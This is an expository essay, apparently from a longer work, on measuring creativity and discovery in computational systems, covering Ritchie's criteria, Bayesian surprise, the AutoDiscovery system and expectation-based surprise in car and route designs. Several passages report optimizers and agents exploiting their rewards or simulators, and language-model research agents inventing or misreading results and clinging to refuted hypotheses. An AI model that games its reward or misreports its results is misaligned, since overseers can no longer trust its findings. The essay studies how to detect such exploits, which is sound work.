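Criterion 10a is the strangest of the three, because RASTER's images are near copies of existing pictures. Ventura replies that the web pictures would belong in the inspiring set, I, only if they guided the search, and that they don't because RASTER generates each image at random, regardless of what came before. This is a fair reading of Ritchie's loose definition, but RASTER does use the pictures to select which images to keep. If the pictures counted as the inspiring set, and near copies counted as copies, RASTER would fail 10a completely.

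RASTER would also take far too long to be practical, because Ventura's images measure 450 by 350 pixels and there are 2 to the power of 157,500 of them. He therefore describes a faster program, iRASTER, which has an inspiring set of example images and makes new ones by recombining and mutating them. It still compares each new image with a random web picture.

With an inspiring set, seven criteria apply, and iRASTER meets six of them. It still meets criteria 3, 4 and 10a, because its results are recognizable and a small number of them is very unlikely to include an exact copy of an example. Since nearly all its results are outside the inspiring set, it also meets criteria 12, 14 and 16, which measure whether new results are good. It fails only criterion 9, which is about whether the program reproduces its inspiring set.

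Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative and less sure about iRASTER. RASTER is in effect an exploit of the criteria, though for a different reason than in the parcel example. Its images are recognizable, so the value ratings are correct, but recognizability is only a small part of what people want from an artist.

He proposes two repairs. The variety repair adds a criterion that requires a program to meet a large enough share of the other criteria. He admits this may not exclude RASTER, which meets three out of three if only the applicable criteria count. Counting all 18 does not help much either, because so many repeat one another that RASTER scores 1 on 13 of them, on Ventura's own figures.

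The repair for efficiency is a nineteenth criterion, which requires n(R) / n(D ∪ R) to be above a threshold, where D is the set of images that the program discarded along the way. RASTER would certainly fail it, and iRASTER might too. An anonymous reviewer suggested a variant in which a program that takes longer has to produce something of greater value.

An efficiency criterion, which rewards a program for discarding few candidates, addresses the problem of random search but could make matters worse when an optimizer's score is faulty. It would have favoured Feldt's exploit, which appeared almost at once, over a legitimate controller that took many generations to evolve.

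### The fine-tuning measure

A result can also look more impressive than it is because a programmer supplied most of it. Colton and colleagues wanted to measure the programmer's contribution after critics suspected that AM, a well-known mathematics program, owed its best result to carefully chosen input. They borrowed an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a good theory must explain more than the facts it was designed to explain. By analogy, a program gets no credit for results it was tailored to produce, and should also produce good results that nobody built in.

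Their measure compares a program's output with and without some of its input knowledge. Let K be all the knowledge given to the program, including its rules and data, and K′ the part under suspicion. The experimenter runs the program with K, runs it again without K′, and collects the valued results that have disappeared. If D is the set of these lost results, then

ft(K′) = n(D ∩ I) / n(D − I).

The numerator is the number of lost results that were already in the inspiring set, and the denominator is the number that were new. Suppose that deleting one rule from a riddle program makes it lose six good riddles, of which four were in the inspiring set and two were new. The rule has an ft of 2, so it did more to reproduce known riddles than to find new ones. If all six had been in the inspiring set, the denominator would be zero, and Colton and colleagues would call the rule fine-tuned.

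They also define two summaries for a whole program: the share of its knowledge that belongs to some fine-tuned part, and the highest ft of any part. Both exclude parts padded with knowledge that doesn't affect the output.

Colton's own mathematics program, HR, illustrates what the measure rewards. HR forms new concepts from old ones with seven general rules, each of which Colton added so that HR could reinvent a particular known concept. He added one to find elements that are their own inverses in group theory, but the same rule produced the square numbers in number theory. Every rule also helped form concepts that were new to HR's developers. They later replaced two rules with a more general one that covered everything the two had produced and more, which made HR less fine-tuned.

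This is a useful test of how much a result depends on its inputs, but an exploit can pass it easily. Suppose the parcel firm deletes the tunnels from its optimizer's map and the tunnel plan disappears. If val comes from the trackers, the firm has lost one valued plan that was not in I, so the tunnel data have an ft of 0/1, or zero. Deleting the data that led to the plan without turns across traffic would also give zero. The programmers planted neither plan, so zero correctly indicates no fine-tuning in both cases.

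The comparison would be more informative if the firm changed the scoring instead of the input. With trackers that work underground, the tunnel plan would lose its advantage and the discovery would keep its own. But someone would already have to suspect the trackers to make that change.

Colton and colleagues meant the measure mainly as a guide for people improving their own programs, who can record the inspiring set as they go. Its contents are often hard to work out afterwards. The measure also shares the exact-match problem of criterion 10a. Gervás pointed out that WASP would always have an ft of zero, because none of its stanzas was identical to anything in its inspiring set, however similar they were.

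### Later assessments

Jordanous (2022), in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?*, says that researchers once used Ritchie's criteria quite often but now rarely do. Critics objected that the criteria judge the product and ignore the process, and users had to agree on thresholds for each field. She also credits the criteria with some success in comparing story generators and music improvisers. Lamb and colleagues list Ritchie's proposal among many whose reliability and validity are in question, and find no consensus on how to evaluate a creative program.

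Ritchie's criteria did fairly well in a direct comparison. Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, applied five evaluation methods to programs that improvise music and asked developers of such programs what they thought of the results. Bob Keller ranked Ritchie's criteria first and Al Biles third. Biles found the feedback "quite correct" but disliked reducing ratings to yes or no, and Jordanous adds that a list of 18 such answers is hard to interpret. Two rankings are very little evidence, and one of the rival methods was Jordanous's own, although she hid the methods' names from the developers.

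The experiment closest to the problem of exploits is an earlier one that optimized programs against the criteria themselves. Jordanous (2010), in *A Fitness Function for Creativity in Jazz Improvisation and Beyond*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs that improvise jazz. Each improviser's fitness was the share of the 18 criteria it met, with every threshold at 0.5. Jordanous, a jazz musician, listened to two pieces by each improviser and rated how typical they were of jazz and how much she liked them. The improviser's other pieces received the average of these ratings.

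Over several runs, the music developed from something like random noise into pieces she found more pleasing and more like jazz. She left open whether the improvisers had become more creative. The criteria that refer to the inspiring set, I, added nothing because the system didn't have one. The success of the evaluation also depended on reliable ratings, and listening took so long that she could not run the evolution for many generations.

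Jordanous planned to speed it up by computing the ratings, with a genre classifier for typ and a formula based on principles of musical perception for val. Without a listener, val would become one more specified objective, and evolution could produce music that fits the formula but sounds awful. In her 2022 paper she warns of this danger in general terms, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

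Value ratings can also be collected without a panel of judges, from opinions that people have already expressed. Jordanous, Allington and Dueck (2014), in *Using online networks to analyse the value of electronic music*, note how heavily Ritchie's criteria depend on such ratings, and look for them in the follows, likes and comments on the music site SoundCloud. When they ranked a sample of 1,500 users by number of followers, an account in Justin Timberlake's name came 20th, although it followed nobody and took no part in the exchanges between musicians. The team therefore keeps only users who follow somebody and have a follower. This also removes some of the site's many automated accounts, though two such accounts could pass this filter by following each other.

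## Bayesian surprise, from eye movements to automated science

Ritchie's criteria depend on people rating a program's output. Bayesian surprise needs only an observer whose beliefs are probabilities, and that observer can be a program. Vision researchers first used the measure to predict where people look on a screen. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later made it the reward for a system that searches datasets for scientific findings. If changes of belief lead to discoveries, such a system should make some discoveries, but it should also find any errors that change beliefs just as much.

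### Belief change and television snow

Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from two requirements. Surprise needs uncertainty, and it depends on the observer's expectations, so the same data may surprise one observer and not another. They represent these expectations by a prior probability P(M) for each model M of the world that the observer considers. When data D arrive, Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities:

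P(M|D) = P(D|M) P(M) / P(D).

Bayesian surprise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, is then

S(D) = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)],

with an integral in place of the sum if the models form a continuum. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single model.

Bayes' theorem also shows how this differs from Shannon information, which is another name for surprisal. The ratio P(M|D) / P(M) equals P(D|M) / P(D), so the formula becomes

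S(D) = −log₂ P(D) − Σ P(M|D) [−log₂ P(D|M)].

The first term is the surprisal of the data. The sum is the surprisal the data would still have for someone who knew which model was right, averaged over the new beliefs. Subtracting it leaves only the surprisal that comes from not knowing which model is right.

Television snow is the standard example, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the "snow-screen paradox". Suppose a television has 1,000 pixels, each black or white, and a viewer gives a broken aerial a probability of 1/1,024. The set comes on and shows snow, which a normal programme would almost never produce, so the viewer becomes practically certain that the aerial is broken. This first frame has a surprisal of 1,010 bits, 10 for the broken aerial and 1,000 for that particular pattern of pixels. Its Bayesian surprise is only the 10 bits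 for the aerial. The second frame is another new pattern, so its surprisal is still 1,000 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero. In the 2009 journal version, Itti and Baldi state the general rule that data cause surprise only if they change beliefs substantially, however rare the data are.

Baldi and Itti (2009), in *Of Bits and Wows*, propose measuring the information in data by how the data affect the observer. As an observer learns from examples, the surprise of each new one shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number already seen.

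Itti and Baldi use the same reasoning to argue against outlier detection. Data that are very improbable under each of two hypotheses are an extreme outlier, but they provide little evidence about which hypothesis is right.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprise attracts attention by showing eight people 50 video clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games, television broadcasts and other material. The clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total. Four people watched each clip while a camera tracked their right eye, which gave 10,192 saccades, or quick jumps of the eye.

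A computer model ran 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion on small patches of the video. It kept probability distributions for each patch and measured surprise by how much each new frame changed them. Itti and Baldi then compared the surprise where each saccade landed with the surprise at random places on the screen. They did the same for five other measures, including motion, local entropy and outlier-based saliency.

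More than 72% of the saccades went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure was 76% when at least two viewers looked at the same place, 80% for at least three and 84% for all four. Surprise distinguished real targets from random ones nearly 20% better than saliency, the next best measure, and 60% better than entropy, the best of the measures that ignored change over time. One reason may be that a light blinking against a still background remains an outlier for as long as it blinks but is surprising only for a moment.

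Other studies give a more complicated picture. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* compared surprisal and belief change as explanations of children's pupil dilation during a task about water displacement, and found that dilation correlated with the size of the belief change. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, monkeys looked away sooner from very predictable and very unexpected events than from moderately surprising ones. However, that study measured surprisal rather than belief change, and the pattern disappeared in one of its two models after the researchers controlled for other variables.

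The eye-tracking results are good evidence that belief change can predict what people will look at. They have no bearing on whether it can tell an exploit from a discovery, since viewers may look at a goal, a car crash or a fault in the broadcast.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

Reinforcement learning researchers had a similar problem with noise. An agent that has to explore needs some reward when its environment offers none, and early designs used prediction error. The agent learned to predict its next observation and received a larger reward the more wrong its prediction was.

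Suppose an agent has to predict whether a light will be on, and gets a reward of 1 for each wrong prediction. In a corridor where the light follows a fixed pattern, the agent is wrong half the time at first, but it soon learns the pattern, stops earning rewards and moves on. If another light flickers at random, the agent will be wrong half the time forever. It can earn 0.5 per step on average by staying there, so it has no reason to leave.

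This is the "noisy TV problem". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how some researchers responded by rewarding learning progress instead, as Schmidhuber's curiosity reward does. The agent then gets no reward for watching the flickering light. Others rewarded the information an agent expects to gain about how its environment works, which is close to Bayesian surprise.

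An agent stuck in front of a noisy screen is exploiting its reward, like the Pokémon agent that stayed near the animated water. Rewarding learning progress or belief change prevents this exploit, but only because static has no pattern to learn. Most bugs do have a pattern. An agent could learn to predict the upward push that Cheney's simulator gave robots just as it learns real mechanics, and it would earn the same kind of reward for both.

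Amayuelas and colleagues also question whether today's language-model agents are curious. They would call a system curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn and retains what it has learned. In their view, current agents mostly vary how they sample from a fixed model. Some methods with "curiosity" in their name only measure how low a probability a model assigns to its own output. AutoDiscovery comes closer, because its reward depends on how a model's beliefs change in response to experimental results.

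### How AutoDiscovery measures a change of belief

In *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoDS, later renamed AutoDiscovery, a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose an experiment, state a hypothesis about its outcome, write and run a Python program to test the hypothesis, and summarize the program's output. Another agent then checks whether the program followed the plan.

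A dataset allows far more hypotheses than anyone could test, so the system needs a way to choose which to test. Earlier systems looked for variety or, like OMNI, asked a language model what people would find interesting. Agarwal and colleagues think such opinions are unreliable, because even scientists often disagree about the quality of research. They use the language model as the observer and reward the search when it changes the model's beliefs.

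To find out what the model believes, the program asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true, and then asks n more times after adding the test results to the prompt. The model's answers vary because the program samples them at random. Agarwal and colleagues used 30 samples each time with GPT-4o. They represent the belief by a Beta distribution, which is a curve over all the possible values of a probability between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a and b grow. It starts flat, at Beta(1, 1). Every "true" adds one to a and every "false" adds one to b. If the model answers "true" k times before the results and m times after them, the two beliefs are

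before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m)).

Take ten samples each time, with eight "true" answers before the results and none after them. The belief goes from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(9, 13), and its mean falls from 9/12, or 0.75, to 9/22, or 0.41. The Kullback-Leibler divergence needs the constants that scale each curve to a total probability of one, B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. For these two curves it is

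ln [B(9, 3) / B(9, 13)] − 10 × (1/13 + 1/14 + … + 1/21) = 8.58 − 5.42 = 3.16 nats.

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the Bayesian surprise is about 4.6 bits.

This number depends partly on how many times the program samples the model. With 30 samples, 24 "true" answers before and none after, the share of "true" answers changes by the same amount, but the divergence is about 9.9 nats. The formula treats 30 answers from one model as if they were 30 separate observations.

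Agarwal and colleagues also require the belief to change sides. A finding counts as surprising only if the mean moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, or to or from exactly 0.5. They call such a finding a "surprisal", which has nothing to do with the negative logarithm of a probability. The search receives a reward of 1 for a surprising finding and 0 for any other, so the size of the divergence makes no difference to it. With ten samples each time, this has some odd results:

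| "True" answers before → after | Mean belief | Shift in mean | Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.41 | 0.34 | 3.16 nats | 1 |
| 6 → 3 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.50 nats | 1 |
| 10 → 1 | 0.92 → 0.55 | 0.37 | 4.71 nats | 0 |

In the last row, the model goes from complete confidence in the hypothesis to rejecting it nine times out of ten, yet the search gets no reward. The old answers count as much as the new ones, so a belief this confident would fall to 0.5 only if every new answer rejected the hypothesis.

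A coding error can produce exactly the same score as a discovery. Suppose the hypothesis is that people with more schooling earn more, and the model initially answers "true" eight times out of ten. The program that tests the hypothesis mistakenly reverses the schooling scale and prints a strong negative relationship. After reading this result, the model answers "false" all ten times, which gives a surprise of 3.16 nats and a reward of 1. A correct program that printed the same result from an unusual dataset would receive the same surprise and reward. The reviewing agent might notice the reversed scale, but that would be a separate check of the program, which the surprise formula does not include.

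### The search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and chooses where to add the next one with Monte Carlo tree search, a method well known from game-playing programs. To extend a branch, it shows the language model the earlier experiments on that branch and asks for another. It tests the new hypothesis, computes the reward and adds it to the totals of every hypothesis above it in the tree. To choose between branches, it gives each one the score

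UCT(H) = R(H) / N(H) + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H)),

where R(H) is the number of surprising findings on the branch that starts at H, N is a number of visits and C sets the weight on exploration.

Suppose that C is 1 and that a hypothesis with 12 visits has two branches. One has produced 4 surprising findings in 10 visits and scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10. The other has produced none in 2 visits and scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The search tries the second branch next because that branch has hardly been explored. If it keeps producing no surprising findings, its score will soon drop below that of the first. Another rule, progressive widening, allows a hypothesis more branches only as its visits increase.

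If a coding error made several related hypotheses look surprising, the first term would make the search return for more of them. Optimizers normally come to rely on exploits this way, and the language model doesn't have to intend to cheat for it to happen.

### What AutoDiscovery found

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. With GPT-4o, the number of surprising findings was 5 to 29% higher than with other search methods given the same reward and budget, and AutoDiscovery came first on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a greedy search that always extended the best branch did equally well.

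These counts cover findings that surprised the language model, so they measure how well the search obtained reward. They would be just as high if half the findings were wrong.

The team then tested whether people would be surprised too. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field. Three annotators rated each of 1,620 hypotheses, which came from searches on four datasets with four rewards. One reward was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, the program asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward.

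| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in the first column is very large but hard to interpret, because none of the survey's four questions mentioned surprise. They covered annotators' belief in the hypothesis, its usefulness to them and to science, and whether it was interesting. Presumably, Agarwal and colleagues counted an annotator as surprised when this belief conflicted with the test result. If so, annotators who were right would also have been counted as surprised when a faulty test contradicted them.

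The 0.67 also has an arithmetical problem. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the annotators by familiarity with the subject, and the figures for Bayesian surprise are 0.64 for low familiarity, 0.66 for medium and 0.62 for high. An average over everyone in these groups cannot exceed 0.66. The other rewards' overall figures do lie within the range of their groups. A majority vote among the three annotators could explain the 0.67, since it would raise 0.64 to about 0.70 if they judged independently. But it should also have pushed the other rewards' low figures well below their groups' values, and it didn't. The cause may be a different way of averaging or a mistake in the table. Agarwal and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to have much effect on a comparison with 0.11 to 0.21.

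The paper describes the annotators as domain experts, which seems generous. People could take part even if they were "not familiar at all" with the dataset, and the median participant spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

The ratings for interest and usefulness hardly differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these two concepts are too vague to guide a search. It also seems that choosing hypotheses for Bayesian surprise did not make them more interesting or useful to people than choosing them in the other ways.

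### Surprising findings and true findings

Agarwal and colleagues did check the quality of the experiments separately. Two annotators from the research team examined 175 hypotheses from a single run on a dataset about body-mass index. They judged about 98.6% of the experiments valid, meaning that the data allowed the experiment and that it would help to confirm the hypothesis. They judged 98.0% of the programs faithful to the plan. According to the main text, the annotators received the code for each hypothesis, but the appendix mentions only the plan, the analysis and a review summary, all written by language models. Without the code, a reversed scale would be hard to spot.

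Even if the 98% figure is right for all 21 datasets, it covers ordinary and surprising findings together. An error rate of 2% means about 10 faulty tests in a run of 500. If most of those 10 contradict the model's prior, the error rate among surprising findings will be higher than 2%, but nobody has published that rate.

Correct programs can also give wrong answers, and selecting for surprise favors those answers. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 hypotheses a 90% chance of being true, and 900 of them are true. The test detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect in 5% of cases where none exists.

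| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Share of results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test supports it (expected) | 720 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Test does not support it (surprising) | 180 | 95 | 65% |

Although the model's beliefs here are perfectly calibrated and the test is reasonably good, about two-thirds of the surprising results are wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the expected ones. This is relevant to AutoDiscovery because more of its surprising findings went from supported to unsupported than the other way round.

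The language model seems to give up well-founded beliefs more readily than a careful observer would. In a diagnostic test, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, in which its average belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what the balanced evidence would support with no prior belief. Pooling the old and new answers, as AutoDiscovery does, kept the belief at 0.74. The system therefore changes its belief less than the model alone does, but the new answers still count for half.

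One of the printed program outputs shows how weak a test can be. It is a regression on 80 brain donors that tested whether education altered the relationship between Alzheimer's pathology and a late score on a cognitive test. The interaction had a p-value of 0.976, so there was no sign of an effect. But the software also warned of possible strong correlations among the predictors, which make such an estimate imprecise. A language model could easily read this result as evidence that education makes no difference, when the data may not be good enough to tell.

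Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge some of these risks. Their agents occasionally introduced variables not in the dataset, and prompt instructions did not completely prevent this. The researchers warn that this could produce spurious findings without human oversight. They did not label the surprising findings as true or false, so their data cannot be used to compute an AUROC for telling errors from discoveries.

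### Beliefs that keep up with the evidence

In a research changelog from February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the shift in mean belief, which they find sufficient and easier to interpret. They also make the reward grow with the size of the shift, instead of being 0 or 1, because many hypotheses were close to the old boundary. These changes reverse the odd results in the three cases above. The change from ten "true" answers to one now earns the largest reward, and the change from six to three earns the smallest.

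The model can now choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Agarwal and colleagues argue that yes-or-no answers exaggerated moderate beliefs. Their sampling temperature of 0.7 may have contributed by favouring the likelier answer. At that temperature, a model that would otherwise say "true" 75% of the time would say it about 83% of the time. The model can also decline to comment, which distinguishes ignorance from conflicting evidence. These changes should make the measured beliefs more accurate, but a coding error would still change them.

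The 2025 version of AutoDiscovery also asked for the model's prior belief in each hypothesis without mentioning what earlier experiments had found, so it could count the same discovery several times in slightly different forms. Itti and Baldi's theory would have predicted this defect, since a viewer who forgot every frame would keep finding television snow surprising.

To measure how often this happened, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed neuroscience and social science experts hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. For 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that the system had counted as surprising (29.5%), the experts thought earlier findings were already informative. In social science, they thought so for 8 of 32 (25%).

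The team then gave a language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. Across five datasets, the average number of surprising findings in a run of 200 hypotheses fell by 31.8, from 85.1 to 53.3. The paper says this identified about 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, but that is a net figure. About 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because the earlier findings had moved the model's belief away from the result.

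"Spurious" here means that a finding was predictable from earlier ones, not that it was false. Updating beliefs could make coding errors harder to find. Suppose the reversed schooling scale affects a series of experiments. The first wrong result is surprising, and a reviewer might look at it. The system then gives this result to the model as evidence, so later wrong results match its predictions and score low. If a later program codes the scale correctly, its correct result will be surprising. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues say that wider use will require better verification of the evidence, and that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look.

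Rewarding the search with the updated measure made almost no difference on its own, so the team also had to change how the search picks hypotheses. The new version skips hypotheses on which earlier findings have already shifted the model's beliefs, removes near-duplicates and prioritises hypotheses that are least similar to their nearest predecessors. The last rule is novelty search's formula with similarity between texts in place of distance between behaviours. In runs of 500 hypotheses, the changes together produced about 31% more findings that were still surprising under updated beliefs.

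Another group, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), has moved further away from belief change as a goal, writing in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress". They studied a simple research agent's failed runs on two benchmarks that require discovering a hidden law by experiment. On the benchmark that uses altered laws of physics, the most common failure was a claim that the agent's own data did not support, including misread and invented results. In about a quarter of failures on both benchmarks, the agent recognized conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis.

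When an agent invents a result and then believes it, its beliefs change a great deal. Yu and colleagues' system, EpiCompass, therefore records which experiments support or conflict with each hypothesis, reruns every hypothesis on all the accumulated data, and makes the agent review the whole record before it submits an answer. EpiCompass's accuracy was up to 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method on the physics benchmark, and up to 21.0% higher on a chemistry benchmark. It also made fewer unsupported claims.

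These gains are better evidence of discovery than a count of surprises, because the benchmarks compare each answer with a law that the agent can't see. However, the comparison did not include AutoDiscovery, and it used only experiments that returned reliable results. EpiCompass can catch an agent that misreads its data, but if the simulator were faulty, a hypothesis that described the fault would fit the record perfectly.

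Ai2 announced AutoDiscovery as a public tool on 12 February in *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026). Ai2 says users see a table of hypotheses with the system's belief before and after each test, and can click on any row for details. This is a sensible design for flagging, since a researcher surprised by a row can check how the system got there.

In September 2026, Ai2 reported that AutoDiscovery had found an unexpected signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied collection of cancer data, and that researchers at the healthcare organization Providence had since confirmed it. If the confirmation holds up, this is a discovery that began with a high surprise score. Ai2 makes the tool, and one of the tool's developers was on the joint team, so confirmation by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

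## Unexpected designs and moves measured against a model of expectations

AutoDiscovery takes its expectations from a language model, which makes them hard to inspect. Researchers who study product design have used much simpler expectation models, such as a straight line through the top speeds of earlier cars. Anyone can see what such a line predicts and how far a new design departs from that prediction. Whoever builds the model still has to choose what it should predict, and a result that violates one expectation may satisfy all the others.

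### Novelty, surprise and transformation as unexpectedness

In 2014 Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher, who study computational creativity, proposed that novelty, surprise and the transformation of a domain are all forms of unexpectedness. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (Grace and Maher, 2015) describes unexpectedness as the degree to which an artefact violates an observer's confident predictions. These predictions may come from the history of the domain, relationships between an artefact's features or any other knowledge.

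Something is then novel if it violates the prediction that the domain will continue as before. Surprise is the observer's reaction to any violated prediction. Transformation is measured by how much the artefact changes what the observer knows about the domain, a measure close to Bayesian surprise.

| Kind of unexpectedness | What the observer expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New designs will resemble old ones | A laptop with a detachable keyboard, when all earlier laptops had fixed ones |
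| Surprise, from a trend | A feature will keep changing at its usual rate | A car much faster than the trend for its year |
| Surprise, from a relationship | Two features will go together as usual | A laptop with a huge screen that weighs almost nothing |
| Transformation | The old expectations will still hold afterwards | A court ruling that changes how judges decide later cases |

Under the typology, anyone who calls a result unexpected must say what expectation it violated. Like most researchers in their field, Grace and Maher also require the result to have value, and they repeat an old view that something novel without value is "merely weird".

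### Surprising cars

Maher, Brady and Fisher (2013), in *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design*, tried the trend version on a database of 572 cars made between 1878 and 2009. The database covered nine numerical attributes: engine displacement, cylinder bore, piston stroke, two torque figures, weight, frontal area, maximum speed and acceleration. Maximum speed was recorded for only 345 cars, and all nine attributes for only 190.

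For each attribute, the team fitted a straight line against the car's year. A car's surprise was the distance between its actual value and the line's value. They tried three ways of choosing which cars to fit.

The first used every car in the database. It picked out the 1964 Ferrari 250LM for its maximum speed and the Bugatti Type 41 Royale for its engine size. The paper dates the Royale to 1995, but Bugatti built it around 1930. If the database has the same mistake, the program compared the engine size with the prediction for the wrong year. The formula does not distinguish a typing error from an extraordinary car, since either can put a point far from the line.

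A line fitted to every car is also fitted to the imitators of a successful design, which pull the line towards it and make it look less surprising than it was at the time. The second method therefore used only cars from earlier years. It found roughly the same surprising cars for most attributes, except maximum speed and one of the torque figures, where a few extreme early cars had shifted the line for everything that followed. The third method used only the previous ten years, to imitate an observer with a limited memory. Maher and colleagues say that its results depend heavily on the number of years used, but they don't report which cars it found.

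The choice matters for an optimizer too, with generations in place of years. Suppose the best score is 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in the first five generations. In the sixth, the optimizer finds an exploit worth 30, and the best score stays at 30 through the tenth. A line fitted to all ten generations predicts 22.4 for the sixth, so the exploit has a surprise of 7.6. A line fitted to the first five predicts 15, so the surprise is 15, about twice as large. For the seventh generation, a line fitted to the first six scores predicts 26, so the same exploit has a surprise of only 4. A reviewer should use predictions from earlier results only and look for the first result that broke the trend.

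Maher and colleagues welcome this decline. They think rarity alone is not enough to define surprise, because rare events recur and people then find them less surprising. They borrow terms from Edwina Rissland's work on legal precedent, where a "black swan" is a case that changes the law and "grey cygnets" are the similar cases that follow it. Misjudging the first case does more harm to a reviewer's work because the later ones attract less attention.

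The study illustrates a method but does not test it. The team didn't ask anyone whether the Ferrari or the Bugatti was surprising, and left the comparison with human judgement to future work. They also used only straight lines, although a car that is surprising against a line may be ordinary against a curve. Because they fitted each attribute separately, they could not detect a car with an ordinary weight and an ordinary engine that was remarkably fast for that combination.

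### Form, performance and the link between them

An optimizer's result has a form, such as the route of a delivery plan, and a performance, which is its score. A reviewer can have expectations about the form, the performance, or what performance a given form should have. Suppose the parcel firm's archived plans are 100 to 140 km long, with reported driving times of about 2.5 minutes per kilometre, or 250 to 350 minutes in total.

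| Plan | Length | Reported time | Length unexpected? | Time unexpected? | Time expected for that length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 120 km | 300 min | No | No | 300 min | 0 |
| Tunnel plan (exploit) | 120 km | 210 min | No | Yes | 300 min | 90 min |
| Plan with few turns across traffic (discovery) | 130 km | 210 min | No | Yes | 325 min | 115 min |
| Much shorter plan | 84 km | 210 min | Yes | Yes | 210 min | 0 |
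| Long detour | 180 km | 450 min | Yes | Yes | 450 min | 0 |

The expectation about length flags the shorter plan and the detour but misses the tunnel exploit. The expectation about time flags every plan except the ordinary one. The expectation that links length to time flags only the tunnel plan and the plan with few turns, whose scores most need explaining. It would be a good filter for a review queue, but it ranks the plan with few turns, which is the discovery, above the tunnel exploit because its route is longer and takes the same time.

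This expectation can also miss an exploit. If the much shorter plan skips a third of the customers, its reported time is still exactly right for its length.

A better expectation model might separate the exploit from the discovery. Suppose the firm also counts turns across oncoming traffic and finds that ordinary plans take 1.5 minutes per kilometre plus 1.5 minutes per turn. The ordinary plan and the tunnel plan both have 80 turns, so the model predicts 180 + 120 = 300 minutes for each, and the tunnel plan is still 90 minutes faster than predicted. The discovery has only 10 turns, so the model predicts 195 + 15 = 210 minutes. The trackers recorded the same time, so the discovery is no longer surprising.

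This works because the firm happened to record the attribute that explains the discovery and not the one that explains the exploit. If it had recorded distance in tunnels, and some archived plans had used tunnels, the regression would have associated tunnels with short reported times, and the tunnel plan would have matched its prediction too. A model fitted to the trackers' reports includes the trackers' faults in its predictions of driving time.

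Many of the exploits in the evolutionary anecdotes violated the expected link between form and performance. Feldt's controllers braked violently, yet the simulator recorded no force, and Cheney's robots had only a few cells but drifted quickly across the floor. The flipped Lego block, by contrast, was odd only in its orientation. Its score was what a designer would expect from success, because its bottom face was about as high as that of a properly stacked block. Ofria's organisms violated no expectation during the test, because they had evolved to behave there as he wanted. An expectation can also come from a physical limit, such as the top speed of a graphics chip. Exceeding such a limit is much stronger evidence of a fault than departing from a trend.

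Grace and Maher add a requirement that matters for optimizers. An observer should know how confident its predictions are, so that it doesn't confuse the unexpected with what it knows nothing about. In a regression, the standard error of a prediction can measure this. For n earlier results with mean length x̄, it is

s √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter around the line. Take 20 archived plans with a mean length of 120 km, a squared spread Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² of 2,000 and a scatter of 10 minutes. The standard error is 10.5 minutes for a plan of 130 km and 31 minutes for one of 250 km. A plan that is 60 minutes faster than predicted is nearly six standard errors out at 130 km, but fewer than two at 250 km.

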